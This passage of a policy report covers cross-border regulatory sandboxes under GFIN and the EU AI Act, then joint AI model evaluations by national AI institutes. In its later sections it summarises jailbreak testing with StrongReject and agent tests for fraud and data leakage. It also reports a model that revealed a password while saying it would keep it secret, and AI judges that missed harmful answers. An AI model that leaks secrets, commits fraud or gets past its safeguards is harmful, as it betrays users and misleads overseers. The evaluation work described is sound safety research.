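Both firms ended up building tools for regulators. GFIN says so many applicants were in this business because many of the participating countries do not require RegTech firms to hold a licence, which makes a joint test easier to arrange. The two successes therefore came from the part of the market where national rules are the smallest obstacle. Software that marks tumours on a scan is a regulated product in both countries, and its makers should expect more difficulty than Bedrock AI or BR-AG had.

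Bedrock AI later won an Australian government grant after dealing with Australia's securities regulator, which had not supervised its test. GFIN counts this as a benefit of the initiative. The exposure may well have helped, but a firm can also approach a foreign regulator without a joint scheme.

### Why joint approval is so hard to get

Some of the attrition occurs because the chance that every regulator approves a firm falls with each regulator added. If each one independently approves a given firm with probability 0.7, the chance that all n approve is 0.7ⁿ.

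| Regulators that must approve | Chance that all approve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 (as for Bedrock AI) | 24% |
| 6 (as for BR-AG) | 12% |

Each of these regulators approves more than twice as many firms as it rejects, but only about one firm in eight wins approval from six of them. For half the firms to succeed, each of the six would have to approve 89% of the time.

The 0.7 figure is an assumption, and it is generous for a firm that has only just applied. The FCA accepted 13% of applications to its own sandbox in 2025, according to its *Innovation Insights*. A figure of 0.7 is more reasonable for firms that have passed a first screening. Two of the nine firms in the cohort (22%) got a testing plan approved, which is about the rate expected if four regulators each independently approved 69% of plans. Nine firms are far too few to confirm the model, and not all of them faced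 four regulators.

Regulators' decisions are not really independent either. If a product is unfinished or its maker has no partner, every regulator is likely to refuse it for the same reason, and a strong firm is likely to satisfy them all. Regulators who talk to each other through a lead regulator may also come to agree. This raises the chance of unanimous approval above the figures in the table. If the regulators always agreed, the chance would be 70% however many took part.

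Conflicting rules make joint approval less likely than it would be if regulators decided independently. One authority might insist that patient data stay in the country while another insists on inspecting the same data itself. Each might approve 70% of the plans it sees, yet no plan could satisfy both on that point. If four regulators each approve 70% of plans, the chance that all four approve the same plan could be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how their reasons for refusing overlap. Refusals for lack of staff are probably the closest to independent, since one authority's workload has little to do with another's.

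GFIN's documents conflict on whether a firm needed to be accepted by every regulator it applied to. The summary of its 2022 report says that firms had to meet the criteria of every jurisdiction they had applied to. But the report later says that firms that met the criteria of more than one regulator went forward, and the FAQs had told applicants that they could continue with whichever regulators accepted them.

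Under the looser rule, a firm that applied to four independent regulators, each with a 0.7 chance of approving it, would have a 92% chance of being approved by at least two. Only nine of the 38 applicants (24%) passed assessment. To produce a pass rate that low under the same rule, four independent regulators would each have to turn down roughly three-quarters of applicants. Since many firms were not ready for any regulator, it is quite plausible that regulators refused most applicants, and often the same ones. Multiplying approval probabilities is therefore more useful for understanding the testing plan, where several authorities had to agree on one document, than the assessment before it.

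Allen's pessimism about joint sandboxes is justified for schemes in which a start-up signs up a dozen regulators and must wait for all of them to agree. In a smaller scheme, only two regulators need to agree, and a third can observe without a veto. The EU has a procedure of this kind for financial products. The European Commission's *Cross-border testing* offers firms a common form for testing either in several national sandboxes or in one while authorities from other countries observe. An observer learns less than a participant and may trust the results less.

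Running the tests one after another would help too, because the firm could begin as soon as the first regulator agreed. GFIN expected most future tests to work this way, mainly because simultaneous tests need many staff. But the last country may wait a year or more for its results, and by then the firm may have retrained its software.

### What the regulators recommended

The regulators' most useful recommendation was to sign agreements with each other before anyone starts on a testing plan. These would cover the terms of cooperation, the resources each regulator must provide, and the handling of data and confidential information. In the 2020 round, data protection depended on the law of each country a firm had chosen. Regulators discussed consumer data protection with each firm while drafting its plan, so similar questions could come up separately for each of the nine firms. GFIN believed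 that advance agreements could have prevented delays.

For the scan reader, such an agreement would specify which authority may see the scans, whether the scans may leave the hospital, and how many days of statistician time each regulator will provide. It would not make the two countries' device rules compatible.

Staffing deserves as much attention as data, because the regulators lacked IT specialists, data analysts and market participants to help with the live tests. The lead regulators filled part of the gap with their own staff, on top of coordinating applications from 38 firms to 23 authorities. GFIN judged that the lead-regulator method made the process more efficient, and the firms clearly gained from having one contact. But much of the efficiency gain came from moving work onto the lead regulators, and the published rules offered them no compensation. An authority that has led once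 may be reluctant to volunteer again.

Some participants suggested limiting each round to one theme, so that regulators could assign the right staff beforehand and decide which firms they were able to support. The FCA has opened a domestic sandbox cohort for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, and plans more single-theme cohorts because they produce comparable evidence. A joint AI sandbox could likewise limit a round to one use, such as software for reading chest scans. The regulators also wanted longer and more flexible tests, and they wanted success measures agreed before testing begins, which Bedrock AI's case had shown to be necessary.

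The regulators' list does not include a common standard for admitting firms, although they had named the differences between their criteria as a significant obstacle for many applicants. They had ruled out harmonising their rules from the start, which was probably necessary to get 23 regulators to join. Still, a group could agree on a few admission criteria for joint tests without changing its members' general law. For example, it might accept any firm with an authorised partner in each country, if the members' statutes allow it.

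### What the network has done since

GFIN does not appear to have run another cohort. The FCA, which leads and chairs the network, still lists cross-border tests among GFIN's services on its web page *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*, and the last application window mentioned there closed on 31 December 2020. GFIN has not announced an end to joint testing, but its later activities are of other kinds.

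In 2023 the FCA brought together 13 firms and 15 regulators and other organisations for a TechSprint, an event at which teams build software, in this case to tackle greenwashing (misleading claims about a product's environmental merits). The FCA's *GFIN Greenwashing TechSprint* records that the teams worked for three months in the FCA's Digital Sandbox, which provides data and development tools. The event was closer to a technical testbed than to a joint sandbox, because its aim was to develop tools and a single regulator hosted it.

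The network then turned to AI. In July and October 2024, the British and Dubai regulators led roundtable discussions on AI systems that deal directly with financial customers, according to A&O Shearman's *Global Financial Innovation Network report on use of consumer-facing AI* (2025). DFSA (2025) announced the resulting report as a source of insights for regulators around the world. The FCA likewise describes the network's work in 2025 as cooperation and "shared learning".

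GFIN's latest annual meeting, in Jersey, covered digital assets, digital identity and the use of AI by regulators and firms. Ainsworth, one of the hosts, writes in *Jersey, GFIN, and the practical future of financial regulation* that the biggest benefit was learning, and he mentions no joint tests. The network has grown from 12 founding members to more than 90 regulators as a place to exchange information, which no member can block by withholding approval.

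## Setting up joint AI sandboxes under common law in the European Union

European Union member states share a law on AI, whereas GFIN's members had no common law to apply when their requirements clashed. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter requirements for riskier AI systems, obliges every member state to provide a sandbox and allows several states to run one together. No other group of countries has a binding legal basis for joint AI sandboxes.

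Articles 57 to 59 contain the main rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Articles 57 and 58 and left Article 59 unchanged.

### What each member state has to provide

Every member state must have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendments that moved it came into force on 27 July 2026.

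A government can meet this duty by founding a sandbox with other member states or by joining an existing one. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, joining counts only if it gives the country "an equivalent level of national coverage". Article 57 does not define equivalence, but a small state that joined its neighbour's sandbox for medical software would presumably still have to give its banks and employers somewhere to test their AI systems.

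States may also open joint sandboxes in addition to the compulsory one, and this option would probably suit the scan reader best. Two device regulators could run a joint sandbox for medical software alone while each country's general sandbox continued unchanged.

The amendments also allow the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission proposed in 2025 that the office set one up from 2028. The final law makes the sandbox optional and sets no date. It would take only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small companies get priority, but this may help very few of them, because a typical start-up builds on another company's model and so stays under its national authority. The scan reader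 runs on a specialised model, so its maker would also need a national or joint sandbox.

| Sandbox | Who runs it | Which systems | Duty and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Authorities of one member state | Those the state supervises | Compulsory by 2 August 2027 |
| Joint | Authorities of two or more member states | Those the participating states supervise | Optional, but can replace the national one |
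| EU-level | AI Office | Those the AI Office supervises | Optional, no deadline |
| EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | Those for EU bodies | Optional, no deadline |

National authorities coordinate with the AI Office and the data protection supervisor in the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where each member state has a representative. They may use the Board to support joint sandboxes and exchange good practice. Each authority must publish a yearly report, or an abstract of it, on its sandbox's results, incidents and lessons. Article 57 gives the Board no power to make two states work together or to settle a dispute between them over a testing plan.

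### What changes for the company, and what stays in force

Suppose the scan reader's maker enters a joint sandbox run by two member states. It agrees on a testing plan with the authorities, as it did in the Airlock. If part of the trial takes place in real-world conditions, the plan for that part now has to go into the same document.

The authorities cannot waive the AI Act's requirements, because Article 57 gives them no power to do so, but they can use their existing legal discretion to support innovation. For example, a regulator could accept an unusual way of showing that radiologists keep proper control over the software, but it could not excuse the company from showing it. Allen's objection about lost protections is therefore weaker here than in finance.

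If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the test and gave guidance on compliance. In a joint sandbox, the company should therefore make sure that the data protection authorities of both countries are involved.

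Article 57 does not address the risk of conflicting guidance. The protection depends on following the guidance of "the national competent authority", in the singular, and a company with two such authorities may be unable to follow both. A joint sandbox could avoid this by having the authorities agree on all guidance before a lead regulator sends it to the company.

Protection from fines does not cover damages. If the software misses a tumour during the trial and a patient is harmed, the company remains liable under EU and national law. Article 57 does not settle whether the hospital or the regulator is also liable.

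The authorities keep their ordinary supervisory powers. They can suspend a test temporarily or permanently if they find a significant risk that the company cannot effectively reduce, and they must then inform the AI Office. But Article 57 does not let one country's authority stop a test in another country's hospital. The authorities would have to agree beforehand that a suspension by one of them takes effect in both countries.

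Article 59 covers personal data, in this case scans that a hospital collected to treat patients. Data protection law limits their use for anything else. Inside a sandbox, a company may reuse such data to develop, train and test an AI system that serves a substantial public interest in one of several fields, including the detection and diagnosis of disease. The company must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete them when its participation ends or the retention period runs out.

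Article 59 also bars processing that leads to decisions affecting the patients, so it would cover a trial on stored scans but not one in which the software's output influences treatment. Personal data created in the sandbox must not leave it, which would stop testers in two separate national sandboxes from pooling results about identifiable patients. In a joint sandbox, both hospitals would arguably be inside the same sandbox and could pool these results, though the authorities should confirm this before they rely on it.

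At the end of the sandbox, the company receives an exit report and, if it asks, written proof of what it completed. It can use both in the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk product must pass before sale. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out many of these assessments, must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, must do the same. Under Article 58, taking part in one member state's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. A notified body in Sweden therefore could not ignore an exit report just because it came from Spain, though it could still fail the product after giving the report due weight.

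A company that only wants to test its AI in real-world conditions may not need a sandbox. The 2026 amendments extended the rules on real-world testing outside sandboxes to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, subject to safeguards and any other law on testing those products. The maker of the scan reader could choose this route, but it would give up the sandbox's protection from fines.

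### The missing implementing act and the number of sandboxes

Articles 57 to 59 leave much of the detail to an implementing act, a set of secondary rules that the Commission adopts after a committee of member states has voted on them. The act is meant to avoid fragmentation, and the European Commission's *Article 58* requires it to contain common principles on who may enter a sandbox, the procedures from application to exit, and the terms for participants. The act would give the EU the shared admission criteria that GFIN lacked.

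The Commission published a draft implementing regulation on AI sandboxes in December 2025 and asked for comments by January. The draft offers free places to small companies and lets authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025). Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, says in its guide *AI regulatory sandboxes* that a sub-group of the AI Board is helping to prepare the final version.

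The Commission had not adopted the act by April 2026, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a paper for the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) still called it a draft in October. The summer's amendments added sandbox governance as a topic, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries. The Commission wrote its draft before that change and may have to expand it. Until the Commission finishes the act, each state has to design its own criteria and procedures.

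Only Spain had a sandbox in operation by August 2025, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites. Five other states were setting one up, four had declared an intention to do so, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures add up to 26, so one of the 27 member states is missing. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience for guidelines it published that December.

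The count is more than a year old, and more national sandboxes have probably opened since. Marcelin mentions no joint sandbox between member states. Since the Datasphere Initiative lists only seven multi-country AI sandboxes worldwide, the number of joint sandboxes under the AI Act is very small and may well be zero. The AI Office must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should eventually show how many are joint.

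### A pilot with participants from several countries

EUSAiR, an EU-funded project, coordinates pilot sandboxes across the member states ahead of the deadline. In one of them, a tester from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology tried part of the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator, open-source software that the institute is developing for technical tests in sandboxes.

One testing tool might produce a percentage, another a chart and a third a completed checklist, and a regulator cannot easily combine these results or compare them with those from another sandbox. The Configurator software is meant to solve this problem. It offers a catalogue of tests, ten so far, and converts their results into one format. Lawyers, engineers and officials can then view and comment on the same evidence, and the software generates a report with sections for each audience.

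The pilot tested an Italian start-up's assistant that drafts data protection impact assessments through a dialogue in English, French or Italian. EU law requires these assessments before risky uses of personal data. The EUSAiR consortium stood in for the supervising authority and supplied legal experts.

The tester used StrongReject, a published benchmark of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It also used a custom test, which the team built to measure how well the assistant completed its assessments in different languages and with different underlying models.

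In the first StrongReject run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and the assistant resisted the attacks better in a later run. The start-up thus corrected a fault before its product went on sale, which is a main purpose of a sandbox. The Configurator's report on this work became an appendix to EUSAiR's official exit report.

Buscemi and colleagues give no success rates for either run, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also give no results for the second test, so the safeguards might have made the assistant worse at its ordinary work. The start-up knew which benchmark it had failed, and better resistance to those prompts may not carry over to new ones. The evaluation was also not independent, because the tester came from the institute that develops the software.

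The pilot also left out much of the Configurator. The tester ran both tests outside it and imported the results, and the log that is supposed to reveal tampering recorded nothing. It did show that results from different tools can go into one report without anyone rewriting the software.

Even with a common format, technical, legal and subject-matter experts interpreted the same results differently. Two national regulators could do so as well.

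Buscemi and colleagues also point out that a company that helps choose the tests can make its product look good by leaving some out. The Configurator lists the selected tests in its report, so an authority can see what is missing. The authority can also require a minimum set. For the scan reader, the two regulators would do well to agree on that set before they admit the company.

Like Singapore's pilot, this one was cross-border mainly because its participants came from several countries. No national authority used its legal powers, and the pilot did not settle how two authorities would divide responsibility for giving guidance, granting protection from fines and suspending tests.

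### The Council Recommendation of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed in the Council of the EU on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. According to the Council's statement, as summarised in the Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), states should make cross-border sandboxes easier. The agreements behind these sandboxes should settle how the authorities will permit the experiment and share responsibilities, and which legal and administrative arrangements apply.

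States should also set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidential information and a strategy for bringing the product to market afterwards. The authorities need procedures for ending an experiment that fails or could cause harm.

Much of this resembles the advance agreements that GFIN's regulators recommended. The terms that The Brussels Times lists omit the resources each regulator must provide, and two authorities that follow the Recommendation should add them.

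The Commission deliberately chose a non-binding Recommendation. In *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act*, from September 2026, it said it wanted to involve every member state while leaving room for differences in law, resources and experience with innovation. There is probably also a legal reason, since sandboxes of this general kind may include temporary exemptions, and an exemption from a national rule normally has to come from the state that made the rule.

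The Recommendation may add little for sandboxes under the AI Act, because these already have EU rules. The Commission proposed it as a framework for areas that EU legislation did not yet cover, according to its press release in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026). The new principles would be more useful for a trial that goes beyond the Act, such as a self-driving bus that needs an exemption from the road laws of two countries.

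Lawyers disagree about how much regulatory experiments can achieve. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, considers the proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That would require governments to change their rules in response to what they learn, which a recommendation cannot force them to do. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that perpetual experimentation makes the AI Act's rules less stable. The late change of deadline supports that complaint better than the sandboxes do, because a sandbox test does not change the rules for anyone outside it.

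### Arbitrage between sandboxes

Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that companies might choose the less stringent sandboxes. The Act would then mean different things in different countries, even though its text is the same.

Equal legal effect throughout the EU makes this more tempting. Suppose one authority wants the scan reader tested in five hospitals and another would accept one. Notified bodies across the EU would take either authority's exit report into account, and the company would not be fined if it followed the lenient authority's guidance in good faith. A careless authority could therefore weaken standards well beyond its own borders.

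The company would gain less than it might in a financial sandbox, because no authority can waive the Act's requirements, the product still has to pass its conformity assessment, and the company remains liable for harm. Companies can also have good reasons for choosing one authority over another. A start-up might prefer Spain because officials there have already handled a dozen high-risk systems.

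Defenders of the EU's arrangement can reply that central guidance and shared exit reports will contain the problem. Once the implementing act is in force, every sandbox will have to apply common principles on admission and exit. The Commission and the Board can compare exit reports and see whether one authority regularly asks for less evidence than the rest.

Exit reports are the weaker part of this reply because the Commission and the Board may read one only if the company agrees. Publication requires the explicit consent of both the company and the authority. A company that sought a lenient regulator has a strong reason to refuse. Authorities could make consent a condition of entry, if the implementing act allows it. The reports also have to be worth comparing. A policy note by CybeRights (2026), a project at the University of Florence, argues that sandboxes will deliver their promised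 benefits only if authorities deliberately design them for learning.

The danger is still a prediction, because only one sandbox was operating in August 2025 and companies had no choice of sandbox. Central guidance will probably work well for admission criteria and paperwork, but less well for an official's judgment of how much evidence is enough. A joint sandbox handles that judgment better because its members have to reach it together.

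### What the EU has that a wider group lacks

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so the scan reader's two regulators would start from the same definition of a high-risk system and the same requirements. EU rules on medical devices and personal data are also largely the same across member states.

If two countries disagree about what "equivalent" coverage means, the EU's Court of Justice can give an interpretation that binds national courts across the EU. The Commission can also sue a government that fails to provide a sandbox, and the government may eventually face a financial penalty.

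The Commission, as the EU's common executive, drafts the detailed rules, can provide technical support and has AI Office staff who follow the national sandboxes. GFIN left these tasks to its lead regulators.

Despite these advantages, the EU has moved slowly. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but more than two years later its sandbox deadline had slipped by a year and the implementing act was still a draft. So far, the law has done more to settle what a sandbox means for a company than to get sandboxes open.

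If Britain, Canada and Singapore set up a joint sandbox, they would have to write common definitions, a way of settling disputes and a secretariat into their agreement. None would have to give weight to another's exit report unless it had agreed to. They could copy much of Article 57 into a memorandum of understanding, but its protection from fines would work only if each country's law allowed its regulators to promise it.

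## Evaluating the same AI model in several countries

Britain, Canada and Singapore would need a detailed agreement to run a joint sandbox, but they already test AI models together without one, through a network of national AI institutes. The countries do not need the same product law to carry out these joint evaluations.

### The network and its members

The institutes launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to stress measurement. The membership was the same when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice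 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network's founding text is a *Mission Statement* (2024), not a treaty, and it builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul AI summit that May. The US was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, and the UK became coordinator when the network changed its name. The network has no publicly known secretariat or budget of its own, so the work seems to fall on whichever institutes lead an exercise. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that members and several nonprofits announced more than $11 million at the launch, but this was for research into the risks of AI-generated content.

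### Three joint exercises

The network published three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The third had two strands with different leaders.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual tests, February 2025 | Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two, unnamed | Two, unnamed |
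| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Test items | Not published | 699 prompts, fewer in some languages | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks, ten attempts at each |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Australia and Japan also ran one language each | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

In the pilot, three institutes evaluated the same model with school mathematics problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The US institute also tested it in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that some of these tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. The institutes used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to test jointly.

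The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. On privacy, however, English scored below the other languages, and for one model it was about 14 percentage points below the best of them. A separate strand covered cybersecurity.

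The third exercise moved from testing conversation to testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent might commit fraud or leak sensitive information. One model behaved safely in about 46% of these tasks and the other in about 23%. In the cybersecurity strand, the stronger model solved about two-thirds of the hacking puzzles in an easier set and a tenth of those in a harder set.

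These scores say little about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The institutes themselves treated method as the main result.

The network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for one and found none. Singapore and Korea have since run a smaller test of their own to see whether agents leak data during ordinary customer service and office work, when nobody is attacking them (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

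Meanwhile, the network's members have turned to writing guidance. Their first document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers computer-graded tests that use existing questions. It leaves out agents, which the members plan to work on next.

### From the question to the result

A joint evaluation starts with agreement on what the test should measure, which can be hard to reach. In the agent exercise, graders disagreed about whether it was safe to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. If the institutes don't settle such questions, the same action can pass in one country and fail in another. Seah and colleagues recommend deciding what counts as a pass before the test, task by task where necessary.

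The institutes then fix the prompts and settings. Under the network's guidance, scoring rules should always be the same, but evaluators may prompt a model in different ways if they want to find out the most it can do.

The reading test in the pilot shows how much this choice matters. It used the F1 score, which rises when an answer contains the right words and falls when it contains extra ones. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3%. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5%. The US wrote more prescriptive instructions, asked the model to reason step by step, and got 82.7%. All three figures are valid, but a government that saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The American figure is the best guide to what the model can do with help, while the British one is closer to what a user with a plain question would get.

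### A higher score from the same model

The mathematics test produced a different, unintended kind of gap. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering, and Singapore and the US used the same eight examples. But Singapore reported 89.9% correct and the US 96.4%.

The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found two causes: the limit on answer length and the way each program picked out the final answer from the text. Suppose a model needs 300 words to work through a problem and gives the right number at the end. If an institute cuts it off after 250 words, the number never appears and the program records a mistake. A program also records a mistake if it looks for the number in the wrong place.

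After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% and its measured error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, although the model had not changed. The UK's score was 94.8%, 1.6 points below the American one. Different worked examples may explain the remaining gap, since the institutes mention shared examples only for Singapore and the US.

An institute testing alone would have had little reason to suspect that 89.9% was wrong, which is probably the best argument for joint testing to come out of the exercises. Two regulators who get different scores for the scan reader should therefore compare their code and logs before they look for differences between their patients.

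### Translation, repeated runs and grading

Translation can change what a prompt asks. In the second exercise, one English prompt asked the model to help "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a verb meaning "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Canada's Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but its graders judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer tested anything harmful.

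Tests of agents are even harder to translate because agents use tools written in code. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool fails, and the agent may wrongly appear incompetent or even safe.

The next step is to run the model, preferably more than once. In the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. The standard error of a pass rate p over n tasks is √(p(1−p)/n). For a pass rate of 46% over 156 tasks, that is about 4 percentage points, so chance could move the result by about 8 points either way. Seah and colleagues sensibly relied more on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

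In the cybersecurity strand, the agents had ten attempts at each puzzle. The uncertainty fell over the first five and then levelled off, which suggests that five would have been enough. The institutes also varied the settings. Rewording the prompts had no significant effect on success, but raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, clearly worsened one model's performance but not the other's.

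Some attempts failed because of technical faults outside the models. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts on the easier set and 13% of the other's. More capable models might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably still understate what the two models could do.

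Human grading is slow and expensive, so the institutes also used language models to grade the answers and compared their grades with those of human graders. The two sets of grades clearly differed in Japan's results for one model.

| 400 responses to Japanese prompts | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Human: acceptable | 319 | 0 |
| Human: unacceptable | 40 | 41 |

The judge rated about 10% of the responses unacceptable, while people rated 20% unacceptable. The Japanese team thought the judge was promising as a screening tool because it never rejected a response that people accepted. But it missed about half of the unacceptable responses, which a screening tool is supposed to catch.

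A common reason was that the model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In a French test, a model that had to keep a password secret replied that it could not reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The judge recorded that the model had kept the secret.

In the second exercise, judges and human graders disagreed most in Japanese, on 18.9% of the responses. The true disagreement may have been larger, because the graders could see the judge's verdicts. For the third exercise, the institutes moved the verdicts to a separate sheet. Disagreement then ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language, and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone.

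Human graders also disagree with each other. A French and an English grader read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought there was enough detail to act on.

The last step is to reconcile the results by finding out whether a gap comes from the model, the translation, the settings or the graders. In the second exercise, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model really did answer differently. This suggests that the graders didn't cause most of the mismatches, but a poor translation can also make a model answer differently. Small gaps may not need an explanation. On one set of 48 prompts, Japan found 91.7% of a model's responses acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one response.

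### Who runs the tests

Only the pilot broadly compares institutes running the same test. Members later mostly divided the work, so a gap between Japanese and English scores usually reflects the language tested rather than differences in how Japan and Singapore test.

Adan and colleagues examined each member's documented role in the three exercises. The lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. As far as the published records show, Kenya and Canada did not run a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, including tasks on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position takes part in an evaluation without gaining the ability to conduct one. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the model and the lead on at least one part of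 the work.

When one institute runs every test on one platform, it removes many of the differences that caused trouble in the pilot. After the second exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concluded that common infrastructure made joint testing more efficient. But a mistake in a common platform affects every country's results, and there is no second score to reveal it. A sensible compromise is for one institute to run the full set of tests and the others to each repeat a sample on their own equipment. Australia and Japan did something close to this with Mandarin and Japanese.

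The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the division of work.

### What a joint evaluation cannot do

A joint evaluation does not license a product or waive any rule, so a good result would not bring the scan reader's maker any closer to selling it, and the network could not take it off the market after a bad one. The published results would also be of limited use to a regulator, because Vij and colleagues name the two models but not which scores belong to which, and Seah and colleagues do not name theirs.

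The network also cannot require developers to provide a model. So far it has avoided this problem by relying heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To test an unreleased model, the institutes need the developer's consent. The American and British institutes obtained it twice in 2024, for joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*) and then of OpenAI's o1. Each time they had access to the model for only a limited period.

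Companies can also stop consenting to tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might not let the British institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The American institute signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). But the US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). An American company could therefore agree to a test at home and refuse the same test by a group of ten governments.

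### Access and the right to publish

Even a willing developer will set terms, and two recent examples, both for private evaluators, show what a multinational team would have to negotiate.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of Anthropic employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

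OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments". It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with others on lesser terms | Four organisations |
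| Access | Similar to an employee's for the six | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | No company veto for the six | Independent |
| What the company can ask for | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and delay |

Anthropic's terms give one small group unusually deep access. OpenAI's terms bring in more organisations, so one is more likely to notice what another missed, but OpenAI can ask for reports to be delayed. If a report on a dangerous fault comes out after the model does, buyers and regulators will have made their decisions without it.

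A multinational team would first have to settle who gets access to the model. A company that trusts six people from one nonprofit may hesitate to give employees of ten governments access, especially if it has not released the model. The team could send a few people on behalf of all the members, but the institutes that sent no one would then rely on work they could not repeat, much as Kenya and Canada have done.

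The members would also need to know what their evaluators are allowed to tell them. A public report can leave out trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, while the participating governments see the full text. Neither company's announcement settles what evaluators could share with a group of states. A developer might agree to show an unredacted report to its own government but not to the other nine.

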